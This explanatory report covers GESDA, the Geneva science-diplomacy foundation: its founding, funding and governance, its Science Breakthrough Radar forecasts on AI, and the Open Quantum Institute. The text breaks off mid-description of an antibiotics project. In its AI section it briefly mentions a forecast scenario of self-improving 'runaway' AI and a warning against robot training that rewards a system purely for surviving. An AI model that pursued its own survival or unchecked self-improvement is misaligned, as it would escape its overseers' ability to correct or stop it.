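# GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, and its work on AI and quantum computing

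## How GESDA was founded, who pays for it and who runs it (2018 to 2020)

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a private Swiss foundation that tries to tell diplomats which scientific advances are coming and to bring governments, researchers, companies and citizens together before those advances arrive. The Swiss Confederation and the canton of Geneva created it in 2019 with the support of the city of Geneva, and all three have funded it. It has no regulatory power. It surveys researchers and publishes the results in the Science Breakthrough Radar, holds a yearly summit, and starts its own projects. The first of these, the Open Quantum Institute, is now based at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva.

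A working group proposed the GESDA foundation in 2018, the government approved it on 20 February 2019 (under the shorter acronym GSDA), and it began operating in January 2020. Digital Watch's directory entry *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator* wrongly gives 2013 as the founding year, although its text dates the launch to September 2019.

### Why Switzerland wanted it

Swiss officials gave two reasons for creating GESDA, one about science and the other about Geneva. "International Geneva" is the usual name for the cluster of UN bodies, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations in and around the city. Hosting them gives Switzerland, a small neutral country, influence in world affairs that it would not otherwise have, and other cities would like to host them.

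*Federal Council strengthens Switzerland's position as host state* (2019) reports that the Swiss Federal Council approved the foundation and, on the same day, asked parliament for 111.8 million francs to support Switzerland's role as a host state from 2020 to 2023. The council wanted Geneva to be the best place to discuss the issues that would dominate the coming decades, such as advances in genetics and the effect of artificial intelligence on work.

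At the press conference, the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the foundation would mostly set aside the city's "classic" humanitarian concerns and look at how to regulate fast-moving technology such as drones, automated cars and genetic engineering. Swissinfo's *Switzerland moves to boost International Geneva* also reports Cassis saying that the city's reputation must be strong enough to withstand competition. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, the former Nestlé chief executive whom the government had just named president of the foundation, told the same press conference that technology was moving so fast that "politics can't keep up".

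By the first summit, in October 2021, Cassis was also citing fear of a "new Cold War" over science and technology as a major motive for creating GESDA, along with the wish that poorer countries should share in the benefits, according to Keaten's Associated Press report, *Swiss-backed project aims to avert new 'Cold War' in science*. Neither reason appears in the 2019 announcement, so it is hard to know how much they mattered at the time.

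Switzerland's interest in hosting international organisations has grown since then. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Council allocated 269 million francs to International Geneva, citing the financial problems of international organisations and competition between states to host them (*The Federal Council is investing a quarter of a billion Swiss francs*, 2025).

### Science diplomacy, and what anticipation adds

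Science diplomacy is the use of scientific knowledge and cooperation in relations between states, and the use of diplomacy to support science. A 2010 joint report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and Britain's Royal Society introduced the standard division into three activities. Science *for* diplomacy uses research cooperation to improve relations between countries. Science *in* diplomacy provides evidence for foreign policy, and diplomacy *for* science makes international research easier.

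CERN, founded in 1954, is the usual example in Geneva of science bringing countries together. GESDA's *How it all started* says that German and Israeli scientists made their first contacts after the Second World War there, and that researchers from Eastern and Western Europe worked together there while their governments barely spoke to each other. It also cites the 2015 talks in Lausanne on Iran's nuclear programme as an example of science in diplomacy. Two physicists, the American energy secretary Ernest Moniz and the head of Iran's atomic agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, got credit for unblocking those negotiations.

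In both cases the science already existed when diplomats got involved, and GESDA's founders wanted scientists and diplomats to start talking earlier. Their usual example is CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing technique that dates from 2012. By the time its inventors won the Nobel Prize in 2020, laboratories had adopted it widely, and GESDA complained that there were still no international guidelines for using it. The founders argue that the rules might have kept pace if scientists and regulators had begun talking before the technique spread. That is plausible, but the example is weaker than it looks, because the scientists did start discussions with regulators early on and the guidelines still did not appear. This suggests that lack of warning was not the only obstacle.

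The foundation looks 5, 10 and 25 years ahead and sorts what it finds under three questions, which GESDA's *Activities* sets out:

- Who are we, as humans, in an era of robots, gene editing and augmented reality?
- How can we all live together, and which technologies could reduce inequality and improve well-being?
- How can we supply the world with food and energy while regenerating the planet?

These are broad enough to include almost any branch of research. In 2020 GESDA chose a narrower set of four areas: quantum technology and advanced AI, human augmentation, ecological regeneration and geoengineering, and science diplomacy.

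Anticipation only helps if some time passes between the warning and the technology's arrival. In an interview for Swissinfo's *Can a science and diplomacy partnership save the world?* (2026), GESDA's director general, Marilyne Andersen, said that for new technology this time had gone, and with it the safe period for discussing rules, "because there is already a race going on". Andersen proposed acting on what is known now to avoid playing catch-up, but for a field like AI the admission weakens the case for having an anticipator.

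### From a Red Cross meeting to a foundation

The idea for GESDA dates from June 2015, when Peter Maurer, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked Patrick Aebischer to speak to the organisation's 400 field delegates. Aebischer was then president of EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The talk was about the disruptions that digital technology, robotics, health care and environmental change would probably bring over the next ten years. The delegates then worked out what these might mean for their operations, and the Red Cross was to pay for projects in response.

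That same spring Didier Burkhalter, then foreign minister, had set up a working group called Geneva+ to think about the city's future. In June 2017 Aebischer and two EPFL colleagues, Stéphane Decoutère and Gérard Escher, sent the group a proposal to do for the whole of International Geneva what they had done for the Red Cross. The group adopted the idea in its final report in 2018 and presented it to Cassis, Burkhalter's successor.

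Aebischer was also vice-president of the group that received the proposal. He and the group's president, Fulvio Pelli, then worked out the final version with Cassis and the ministry, and in February 2019 the government made Aebischer vice-president of the resulting foundation. People often run the projects they propose, and nothing in this was improper, but the circle of people involved was small and has stayed small. Decoutère had a seat on the board in 2025, and GESDA's *Acknowledgements* for the 2026 Radar lists Escher as senior adviser to the board. Alexandre Fasel, who signed the Geneva+ report, later became the government's special representative for science diplomacy and then state secretary at the foreign ministry. Most of the record of the founding comes from the founders themselves.

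The federal and Geneva governments approved GESDA's statutes in 2019. The statutes make GESDA an independent private foundation. Under Swiss law, a foundation has no owners or members. It is a set of assets dedicated to a stated purpose, run by a board and supervised by a public authority that checks that the money serves that purpose. GESDA's purpose is to develop "an instrument of anticipation and action", with priority for international public-private partnerships and for projects that answer technological challenges and spread the benefits of science more widely. The statutes therefore provided for business involvement from the start.

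### The forums and the board

The foundation's structure copied the three steps of the Red Cross meeting. An Academic Forum would identify the science, a Diplomacy Forum would work out responses, and an Impact Fund would help pay for them. The first heads of the Academic Forum were Joël Mesot and Martin Vetterli, the presidents of the federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne. Michael Møller, a former director-general of the UN Office at Geneva and another signatory of the Geneva+ report, chaired the Diplomacy Forum. During 2020 they and the staff gathered about 100 people and produced twelve briefing papers on emerging science.

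At first the Diplomacy Forum represented everyone outside academia, including philanthropists, companies and ordinary citizens. By 2022 GESDA had a separate Impact Forum for philanthropy and business under Aebischer, and planned a Citizens Forum under Mamokgethi Phakeng, vice-chancellor of the University of Cape Town (GESDA, 2022). The chairs have since changed. Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, was chairing the Diplomacy Forum in 2025, and Michael Hengartner, president of the board that oversees the federal institutes of technology, led the Academic Forum for the 2026 Radar.

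The foundation board sits above the forums and, under the statutes, has between nine and fifteen members. The government picked the first president and vice-president itself. In May 2019 the foreign ministry added Matthias Egger, an epidemiologist who chaired the research council of the Swiss National Science Foundation, as the Confederation's representative (FDFA, 2019).

GESDA's *Two renowned members of the international research community* (2025) lists thirteen members as of April 2025. GESDA classes five of them as people from research, four from politics and diplomacy, two from the private sector, and two from citizens' groups and the media, including Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief of *Nature*. Egger is no longer listed. Fasel, the state secretary, attends as a permanent guest.

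Brabeck-Letmathe was still chairman then, six years after his appointment. As the chief executive, Sandro Giuliani, prepared to leave, GESDA (2024) announced that Brabeck-Letmathe would take over daily operations from January 2025 with the help of a board member, Urs Gasser. This arrangement ended on 15 April 2025, when Andersen became director general. Andersen, a physicist by training, is a professor at EPFL known for research on daylight in buildings, and kept a part-time post there. The board instructed Andersen to lead the foundation through a growth phase lasting until 2032 and to help make its finances sustainable.

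### The money

For the pilot phase, from 2019 to 2022, the foreign ministry gave 3 million francs over three years. The canton and the city approved 300,000 francs each, subject to parliamentary consent. This brought public funding to 3.6 million francs, or about 1.2 million a year. The government said from the start that sponsors would add to it.

In March 2022 the Swiss Federal Council extended GESDA's mandate to 2032 and promised to triple the federal share to 3 million francs a year for ten years from 2023, or 30 million in all (*Science diplomacy*, 2022). It called the pilot phase a success, based mostly on a first Radar and a first summit, both less than six months old, and counts of the scientists and guests who had taken part. The Council was judging a body it had founded and was funding, and it was too early to say much about results.

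The same decision gives the best public indication of the budget's size. The federal government said that 3 million francs would cover just under a third of the foundation's budgeted basic costs, which puts those costs at a little over 9 million francs a year. It is much less clear who pays the rest. The canton had not yet decided on its contribution when the federal government announced its own. GESDA thanks both the canton and the city as "Public Contributors" in the 2026 Radar but does not give amounts. If each had kept contributing roughly 100,000 francs a year, as in the pilot phase, other donors would have had to contribute about 6 million a year.

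Some private funders are known through the projects they support. The Swiss bank UBS funds the Open Quantum Institute, and the Wellcome Trust, a British health research charity, backed a training curriculum in "anticipatory leadership" that GESDA launched in June 2024. Donors who fund specific projects have at least some influence over which projects exist.

The federal grant looks reasonably safe politically. GESDA's first 3 million francs came from the host-state budget, and the Swiss Federal Council has asked parliament for 130.4 million francs for host-state policy from 2026 to 2029. The governance of new technologies is one of that policy's four fields of action.

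### The objection to Brabeck-Letmathe

Some people objected to a former head of Nestlé chairing a body that receives public money and has a mission to serve humanity. *Nestlé and the Privatization of Water* (Frederick, 2019) argued against the choice at length six months after the announcement. A European water campaign site carried the opening of the article under the title *Swiss development aid, Nestlé and the Privatization of Water*, crediting it to Global Research.

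Franklin Frederick, a critic of water privatisation, pointed out that Nestlé had a long record of fighting regulation, including under Brabeck-Letmathe, and above all the rules on marketing infant milk. Aebischer, the foundation's vice-president, had sat since 2015 on the steering committee of Nestlé Health Science, which had premises on the EPFL campus. Frederick concluded that the foundation's real purpose was to prevent regulation that might limit private profit, and predicted that it would propose self-regulation by industry whenever a conflict became too obvious to ignore.

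The conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Frederick was writing before GESDA had started work and inferred its purpose from two appointments. The article also describes the foundation as a body meant to regulate technology, which it never was. GESDA's early plans listed a new international regulatory body and a global framework agreement among the results its work might lead to. Those plans are only weak evidence, but they count against the claim that its secret aim is to stop regulation.

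A more modest version of the complaint is harder to dismiss. One of GESDA's three founding questions is how to feed the world, and its chairman, Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, spent his career at Nestlé. He also kept the honorary title of chairman emeritus there while he chaired GESDA. Swissinfo's *Nestlé, Brabeck-Letmathe relinquishes title of chairman emeritus* reported that he would give it up only when he was 81. The title does not suggest that he had any control over the company, but it still tied him to it.

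Neither the government nor GESDA seems to have answered Frederick directly. The closest thing to a defence came before the article, at the launch in February 2019. Brabeck-Letmathe said there that "the big challenges of the future need regulation", which is the opposite of the view Frederick attributes to him. Aebischer said that by combining their networks the founders could learn what was happening in laboratories and help close the gap between technology and rules. Those connections are probably useful, but his argument doesn't address the worry about whose interests come with them.

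The governance rules deal with part of that worry. A board of at least nine people from different backgrounds makes it difficult for one company or sector to outvote the rest, and in 2025 only two of the thirteen members were classed as private-sector. That count slightly understates the board's business ties, since Aebischer is classed as a researcher. Public supervision of foundations should catch spending outside the stated purpose, but not a programme that leaned towards business, because partnership with business is part of that purpose. The spread of seats also does little to limit a chairman's ordinary influence over the agenda, and from January to April 2025 the man leading the board was also running the organisation it oversees.

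## The Science Breakthrough Radar and its forecasts about AI (2021 to 2026)

The Science Breakthrough Radar is GESDA's main publication, and most of the foundation's other work starts from it. It is a website with a brief on each of several dozen research fields, describing what researchers in the field expect within 5, 10 and 25 years. The first edition came out in October 2021, so its five-year forecasts fell due in 2026 and can now be checked.

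### How GESDA makes it

GESDA's Academic Forum first chooses the Radar's fields, based on where it thinks important breakthroughs will happen. Each field has a committee of researchers under an academic chair, who works with GESDA's staff to pick four sub-fields. For the October 2025 edition GESDA had more than 30 committees, 13 of them new. When a topic comes up that no committee covers, GESDA invites a researcher to write a short essay on it, and some of these topics later get their own committees.

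The committee then meets online for two to four hours. Participants receive three questions beforehand: what breakthroughs may lie ahead, what stands in the way, and when the field might overcome those obstacles, with what consequences at 5, 10 and 25 years. A lead discussant opens the discussion of each sub-field, and everyone else joins in. GESDA publishes the participants' names but does not attribute remarks to them or ask them to agree. Its science writers turn the discussion into a brief, which the participants can edit and the chair signs off.

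The group has between 30 minutes and an hour for each of the four sub-fields, which is a short time to cover three time horizons spanning 25 years. The published method also has no step where participants give probabilities or say how to tell whether a breakthrough has happened.

Not every brief is written from scratch. In *My contributions to the 2024 GESDA Breakthrough Radar* (2024), one of the writers listed ten topics and said that some dated from previous years and had only been lightly updated. If a writer carries a five-year forecast over to the next edition, the date it refers to moves later. For example, the five-year entry on quantum computing in a list of forecasts that was online by April 2024 still counts progress from the algorithms "that existed in 2020".

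The expert briefs make up the first of four parts, which GESDA calls "pulses". GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar* defines them as follows:

- The Pulse of Science contains the briefs and their dated forecasts.
- The Pulse of Diplomacy contains selected proceedings of the yearly summit, where ministers, diplomats and heads of international organisations discuss what the advances might mean.
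- The Pulse of Impact tracks patents, start-ups and private investment.
- The Pulse of Society follows how the press and social media discuss the same topics.

For the October 2024 edition, GESDA analysed 30,114 companies for the Pulse of Impact, and 1.3 million press articles and more than 10 million social media posts for the Pulse of Society. These two pulses describe investment and opinion at the time, and only the Pulse of Science contains forecasts. GESDA's current description of its method leaves out the pulses and adds "Sense-Making Labs", small online meetings where scholars from the social sciences and humanities work out what a forecast could mean for people and societies.

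### Editions and numbers

When the Radar was launched, the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations in Geneva, in *GESDA* (2021), reported that it identified 216 breakthroughs and drew on more than 500 experts. Aebischer called it a "beta version". The published totals have grown since:

| Version | Topics | Breakthroughs | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 18 | 216 | over 500 |
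| Undated, between 2021 and 2024 | 42 | 324 | over 1,542 |
| October 2024 | 40 | 348 | 2,100 |
| October 2025 (labelled "2026") | 43 | not given | 2,390 |
| Website, autumn 2026 | 42 | not given | over 2,400 |

The later counts of scientists are cumulative. GESDA (2025) gives 2,390 as the number who had contributed since the start, or about 56 per topic over five editions. The number of breakthroughs depends on the format. Each full brief has four sub-fields and three horizons, so it always lists twelve "breakthroughs", and 18 topics give 216. The later totals, 324 and 348, are also multiples of twelve and would fit 27 and 29 full briefs, with the remaining topics covered in some shorter way. The growth from 216 to 348 therefore shows that GESDA covers more fields, but it doesn't measure whether science is speeding up.

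GESDA also concedes, in *The Value of Science Anticipation*, that some communities and regions are underrepresented in the process.

No new edition seems to have appeared in October 2026. The Swiss news agency's report on the opening of that month's summit, *KI und Geschwindigkeitsrekorde der Wissenschaft auf dem Prüfstand* (Südostschweiz, 2026), does not mention one, and in November the Radar's website still carried the previous edition's introductory essay. GESDA now publishes briefs on a rolling basis, which probably explains why there was no new edition. It has also rearranged the site. In November, GESDA's *Science Anticipation* page listed 32 topics under five renamed themes, while its *The Anticipation Summit* page advertised 42 topics that autumn. Rolling publication should keep the briefs more current, but it makes old forecasts harder to check unless each one is dated.

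### The anticipation potential score

The Radar takes its name from a circular chart on which each topic is a dot. A dot's distance from the centre shows the topic's "anticipation potential", a score for how useful early attention to the field would be. GESDA bases the score on a survey of researchers and has changed its definition at least twice.

In the oldest version, GESDA asked panels of scholars how long a field would take to mature, how far it would transform science and industry, how aware of it people already were, and how it might affect people, society and the planet. The panels also judged how much progress depended on several disciplines working together. Fields ranked high if they were far from maturity, disruptive and little known. In GESDA's worked examples, ocean stewardship ranked first, partly because few people were aware of the need to harness the oceans' biochemistry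 and partly because repairing the ocean would take many disciplines. Quantum computing ranked lower because many countries and companies were already planning for it.

By 2024 the score had three parts: the uncertainty of future breakthroughs, their transformative effect, and the opportunity for governments to act together now. For example, GESDA's *Collective Intelligence* brief, about how groups think and solve problems, scored 0.508 in 2024 and 0.524 in 2025.

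The present version has two dimensions, each made of two equally weighted indicators. Since GESDA takes a plain average at every level, the whole score comes down to one line:

Anticipation potential = ¼ × (impact on research + impact on people, societies and planet + timespan + openness)

Impact on research covers whether advances would be useful in other disciplines, change the field's concepts, open new areas of research, or explain separate phenomena together. Timespan is how far off the major advances are, from "now" to "beyond 25 years", and a longer wait gives a higher score. Openness is whether the field's directions, theories and instruments are still unsettled.

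Waiting time therefore counts for as much as all the effects on people, societies and the planet put together. If each part runs from 0 to 1, moving an advance from "beyond 25 years" to "now" would lower its score by up to 0.25, even if nothing else about it changed. GESDA says openly that the score measures "scope for action, not urgency". That is defensible but easy to misread. A diplomat who sees a dot near the centre could reasonably conclude that the field matters less, when it may only be closer to arriving.

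Averaging the two dimensions would give a field of the greatest possible significance half the maximum score even if its course were already settled and nobody could do much about it. Multiplying the dimensions would avoid this.

In the survey, researchers rate the significance of their own fields, so they have some reason to be generous. They also read material from the workshop before answering, so the survey is not an independent check on the workshop's conclusions. GESDA describes the scores as comparable from year to year, but they are comparable only while the definition stays the same.

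GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a brief apparently from the October 2025 edition, shows how the score works in practice. According to the brief, researchers see generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) as transformative, but it scores low because they also see it as mature and its effects as well known. They put significant advances in world-modelling and embodied AI close to ten years away and consider them highly uncertain, both of which raise a score. They see the greatest need for international cooperation in AI for science. The current formula does not include awareness or the need for cooperation, so these comments probably describe answers to an earlier survey.

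The low score for generative AI fits Andersen's remark that the safe period for discussing rules has passed. It also means that readers who rely on the Radar's headline number will pay less attention to the technology that governments worried about most in 2025 and 2026.

### What the AI chapter forecasts

The AI brief divides the field into four. World-modelling means giving a system an internal model with which it can predict what its actions will do, and embodied AI means systems that learn by acting in the world, usually as robots. AI foundations covers the basic principles and designs underneath everything else. Counting from October 2025, the forecasts are these:

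| Sub-field | About 2030 | About 2035 | About 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Current designs keep improving and need less data | Models combine more kinds of information; alignment mechanisms reach practical use | "Adaptive creativity" leads to breakthroughs in science and the arts |
| World-modelling and embodied AI | Rudimentary world models work in simulated environments | Agents plan in open-ended tasks; robots learn continually | Human-like manipulation and exploration, with advanced self-awareness |
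| AI for science | Faster discovery in data-rich fields such as genomics | Routine use for hypotheses and simulations in some areas | AI generates and tests theories by itself |
| AI foundations | More robust models that show causal reasoning | New representations replace models built on correlation | Models with built-in alignment become standard |

The same argument underlies all four rows. Today's models learn from text and images, which contain only indirect knowledge of physical reality. They are fluent, but they pick up accidental correlations and cannot reliably work out what causes what. The researchers contrast them with small children, who learn from far less data by experimenting on the world around them. On this view, the next big advances will come from systems that act and observe, not from more data and computing power alone. The brief does record disagreement about whether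 language models can be extended to images and three-dimensional worlds.

The main message on AI in GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* is that the future is unlikely to be "a smooth continuation of current trajectories", and that there is a "growing consensus" that large improvements will require new approaches.

The Radar's forecast on this was much less certain two years earlier. GESDA's *Advanced AI*, a list that was online by April 2024 and probably belongs to the October 2023 edition, treats the future of scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) as an open question. If scaling kept working, AI would probably become superhuman in every domain within 25 years. It might then improve itself, leading to "runaway progress" that would be impossible to forecast and potentially dangerous. If scaling hit a barrier, researchers would turn to other methods. The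 entry gives policymakers two futures to prepare for, as GESDA says its workshops are meant to do. The 2025 table gives only one future per box and omits the runaway scenario.

### Where safety appears

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend and value. The 2025 brief calls safety and alignment "paramount", but neither has a sub-field, so they get no score or row of forecasts. AI safety is also not among the 32 topics on the November 2026 site.

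The subject comes up within other sub-fields instead. Under AI foundations, the Radar forecasts that developers will start designing ethical and safety constraints into systems by about 2030, but that models with built-in alignment to human values and democratic ideals will become standard only by about 2050. Under generative AI, it expects "ethical alignment mechanisms" to be in practical use by about 2035. In its discussion of robotics, it warns against training methods that reward a system purely for surviving.

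This timetable is uncomfortable because robots with human-like abilities and AI that does science on its own arrive at the same horizon as standard alignment, and useful but less capable agents arrive well before it. The brief does not discuss what should happen in between. The meaning of the 2035 forecast is also unclear, since AI companies already train their models on human feedback to make them behave as intended. Either the forecast had come true before GESDA published it, or it refers to something stronger that the brief doesn't describe.

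### How the forecasts have held up

GESDA has said since the launch that the Radar doesn't make predictions. Hengartner, the head of the Academic Forum, told the 2021 summit that "we are simply looking up potential scenarios". But GESDA has also advertised "breakthrough predictions at 5, 10 and 25 years" on its page about the Radar, and statements with dates can be checked whether or not they are called predictions.

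Neither GESDA nor anyone else seems to have published an assessment of the five-year AI forecasts from October 2021, and the oldest AI forecasts still easy to find are from 2023. The nearest thing to a record of 2021 expectations is a panel that GESDA organised that year at Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference at EPFL, while it was preparing its first map of AI.

In GESDA's account of the panel, Jeannette Wing of Columbia University said "causal reasoning will be the next big thing". Four years later, the Radar still listed causal reasoning as an advance for the next five years. Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley thought new fundamental principles would "need human scientists". Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind expected the harder question to be whether people could understand the laws machines found.

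Several of the 2023 forecasts came true early or were already out of date when published. The five-year forecast, for 2028, was that AI would perform almost indistinguishably from humans in language and vision, and that businesses would use it widely for programming and writing. By October 2025, GESDA was already describing models that matched or beat people at many tasks, and coding assistants built into ordinary software. GESDA also forecast in 2023 that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt, might emerge within ten years, but OpenAI's researchers had demonstrated it in GPT-3 in 2020.

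In the Radar's entries on alternatives to deep learning, the five-year entry describes its timescale as "entirely unpredictable", while the 25-year entry confidently predicts that deep learning will remain dominant. The two texts seem to have been swapped and, if so, the writers, the participants and the chair all missed the error.

Three results from 2026 test the newer forecasts, the first of them in mathematics. GESDA's *Deeper Machine Learning*, an earlier AI brief, described models as much less impressive at mathematics and logic and suggested that they might need new methods. The October 2025 edition expected AI to assist mathematicians. A year later, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. This goes well beyond assistance and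 is a large step towards the 2050 forecast of AI that develops theories by itself, though people had posed the conjecture and a proof is not a new theory.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. This looks like an early case of what the Radar forecast for 2030, faster discovery in data-rich fields such as genomics. It is weaker evidence for the 2050 forecast. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody yet knew what the system did. A researcher formerly at the University of Copenhagen said his team had already made essentially the same finding, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

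Robotics has also moved faster than the forecasts in the table. The Radar's forecast for 2030 was rudimentary world models in simulated environments and robots with a limited grasp of reality. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept on a narrow task, and general human-like manipulation remains an unsolved problem.

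The 2030 forecasts on genomics and robotics came true early, and the 2050 forecast on AI for science has partly come true. The forecasts of human-like robots and standard alignment are still open, as is the 2023 forecast that most countries would regulate AI by 2028. Many of the others are too vague to score. Nobody could say when generative AI has achieved "adaptive creativity", or when "new representations" have replaced the old ones. The claim that progress would need new approaches has the same problem, because almost any improvement in training could count as one.

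This is a small test of one field in an exceptionally fast year, and the Radar may do better on oceans or archaeology. But most of the errors that can be checked were forecasts that advances would come later than they did. For GESDA, this is worse than forecasting them too early, which wastes some preparation, because an advance that arrives decades ahead of its forecast leaves diplomats without the time they were told they had.

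### The High-Level Review

GESDA commissioned an outside assessment of the Radar. The High-Level Review began in July 2025, included a workshop at that October's summit and finished with a full meeting in February 2026. Introducing the review, Hengartner said that "we would be remiss if we didn't use our own technology on ourselves".

Stephen Toope, president of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, chaired a committee of ten. The others were:

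- Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, president of EPFL
- Teruo Fujii, president of the University of Tokyo
- Markus Gabriel, a philosopher at the University of Bonn
- Anne Glover of the University of Strathclyde
- Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony
- Lise Korsten, president of the African Academy of Sciences
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study
- Carolina Torrealba Ruiz-Tagle of Andrés Bello University in Chile
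- Patrick Verkooijen, head of the Global Center on Adaptation

GESDA calls the panel independent, and most of its members have no obvious tie to the foundation. EPFL is the exception, since Aebischer used to run it and Andersen still holds a part-time post there.

The committee considered whether the Radar covers the most transformational areas of research, how effectively its method identifies future breakthroughs, and whether it can take in new ideas and changes of direction. It also considered whether the Radar's structure and format suit its purpose, and how well GESDA engages with researchers around the world.

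None of these questions is about whether past forecasts came true. The question about method comes closest, and the committee could have answered it partly by looking back at the 2021 edition, although the first five-year forecasts were not due until eight months after its last meeting. GESDA says the review produced a series of expert recommendations, but its page on the review does not list them. Later in 2026, GESDA included the move to rolling publication and the new scoring formula in an account of its method, but without the recommendations, readers cannot tell whether the committee asked for either change.

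## The Open Quantum Institute (2021 to 2026)

GESDA cites the Open Quantum Institute (OQI) as evidence that its approach works. The institute looks for uses of quantum computers that would serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. It also tries to give access to people in countries that have no quantum computers. GESDA designed it, CERN has hosted it since March 2024, and the bank UBS is its main funder.

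### What a quantum computer does differently

An ordinary computer uses bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a "superposition" of both, as IT4Innovations' *We Support Innovations with Supercomputers and a Quantum Computer* explains. Qubits can also become entangled, so that nobody can describe one without the others, and fully describing n of them takes 2ⁿ numbers. Measuring the qubits gives only one result, so the machine cannot simply try every answer at once. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out so that the right one is likely to appear. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

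Even for those problems, a useful advantage is hard to show. Qubits make errors, and correcting those errors takes many physical qubits for each reliable "logical" one. Engineers call a machine fault-tolerant if it can keep correcting its errors through a long calculation. Programs for ordinary computers also keep improving, so a quantum method has to beat the best current one.

Today's quantum computers are small. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantum Computing User Forum Abstract Booklet* (2026) lists a July keynote on Helios, which has 98 qubits. *LUMI AI Factory advances toward Europe's first superconducting quantum computer* (Jakobsson, 2026) describes a planned machine with error-corrected logical qubits. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that will house it, expects it in autumn 2027.

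### From forecast to institute

Gual Soler (2025) gives GESDA's own account of the institute's origin in *Anticipatory Science Diplomacy*. For the first Radar, in October 2021, experts expected quantum computing to start affecting society within five to ten years, or between 2026 and 2031. They expected it to affect cryptography first, since a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use. GESDA saw this as the right time to act, when the technology was foreseeable but not yet widely deployed.

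GESDA brought together a task force of researchers, diplomats, companies and civil society groups. They met in workshops called "Anticipatory Situation Rooms", where participants learn about each other's motives, constraints and timescales and then design something to try out. The task force identified three problems. Defence and finance companies were doing almost all the work on applications of quantum computing, most regions could not afford to take part, and governments increasingly treated the technology as a matter of national sovereignty. By the end of 2022, all the members had agreed to commit time and resources to testing an institute.

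The idea for the Open Quantum Institute probably did not come from the Radar, though the Radar may have helped to shape the proposal. The institute's *Our journey* dates the design phase from December 2020, ten months before the first Radar came out. It also says that quantum computing stood out from 42 topics, although the first Radar had only 18. Quantum technology was already one of GESDA's priorities in 2020, and the Radar's own score later ranked it fairly low.

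GESDA presented the proposal at its October 2022 summit and spent the next year testing it. Lazuka's *The Open Quantum Institute launches its pilot phase at CERN* reports that about 180 experts contributed. GESDA handed the institute over to CERN on 5 March 2024 for a three-year pilot phase.

### The four lines of work

**Applications.** The institute started with 18 problems that UN organisations and charities face. The examples in GESDA's 2025 slides include delivering food, predicting gastrointestinal cancer, laying out wind farms and capturing carbon. Quantum researchers and specialists in the problem work as a team to turn each idea into a full proposal. The team has to justify the quantum approach, estimate what machine and how much time it would need, and plan a comparison with the best non-quantum method. If outside experts approve, the team tests a small version on a simulator, which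 is an ordinary computer imitating a quantum one, and then on a real quantum machine.

Yiannouli (2025), in *From ideation to proof of concept*, reports that by September 2025 the institute had supported 19 cases, and that eight had gone to the outside experts in May. The institute moved one of the eight on to simulation, gave four teams more time and closed the other three. So only one problem had clearly got past the paper stage, and it had not yet reached a quantum computer.

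Hardware companies donate time on their machines, and the institute passes it on to people in countries with little quantum computing of their own. In December 2025, for example, Qilimanjaro Quantum Tech agreed to provide cloud access to its machines, according to The Quantum Insider's *Qilimanjaro Joins CERN's Open Quantum Institute to Expand Access* (2025). The Open Quantum Institute's *WHO WE ARE* describes the scheme but gives no figure for the hours donated or used. The most advanced use case was still on a simulator in September 2025, so the use cases had probably needed little time on real hardware by then.

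**Training.** The institute's main teaching tool is the "hackathon in a box", a ready-made format for local universities to run short competitions on quantum computing and the SDGs. Gual Soler says hosts are using it "from Costa Rica to Ghana". The Open Quantum Institute's *OQI Global Engagement in 2025* (2025) lists a hackathon in Ghana but only role-playing games in Costa Rica, so any Costa Rican hackathon must have been in another year. In the role-playing games, called "Quantum Diplomacy Games", players see a future in which the technology has gone wrong, then return to the present and negotiate ways to prevent that future.

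For 2025 the institute planned to support six hackathons, in the United Arab Emirates, Ghana, Thailand, Egypt, Uruguay and Greece. Egypt's was the country's first national quantum hackathon and drew over 50 students, and Uruguay's drew more than 70 from 11 countries. In 2026 the institute reported over 45 students at an event in Pakistan and 43 participants at one in Kenya. These four events reached a little over 200 people in places where such training is scarce. That is useful but small, and attendance doesn't measure how many went on to work in the field.

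**Governance.** GESDA and the institute hold informal discussions with diplomatic missions in Geneva and prepare briefs with UN bodies. Their largest recent event was a conference on 6 May 2026, which GESDA's *Quantum Diplomacy in Action* (2026) describes. The conference covered national strategies, patents, energy use and military applications. Contributors included Switzerland, Mexico, China, the European Union, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The institute was to include the conference's non-binding recommendations in a report.

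### The antibiotics case

The case that reached simulation is a search for new antibiotics. Drug-resistant bacteria directly caused about 1.3 million deaths in 2019 and contributed to nearly 5 million, according to the Open Quantum Institute's *Accelerating Novel Antimicrobial Discovery*. Many chemical compounds remain unexplored, but testing them in the laboratory is slow. The non-profit Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP) is working with the quantum software company qBraid, McMaster University in Canada and the University of Cagliari in Italy to predict which compounds are worth testing.

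The team uses a method called quantum reservoir computing, which generally works like this:

1. Researchers describe each molecule as a list of numbers and use the numbers to set up a group of qubits.
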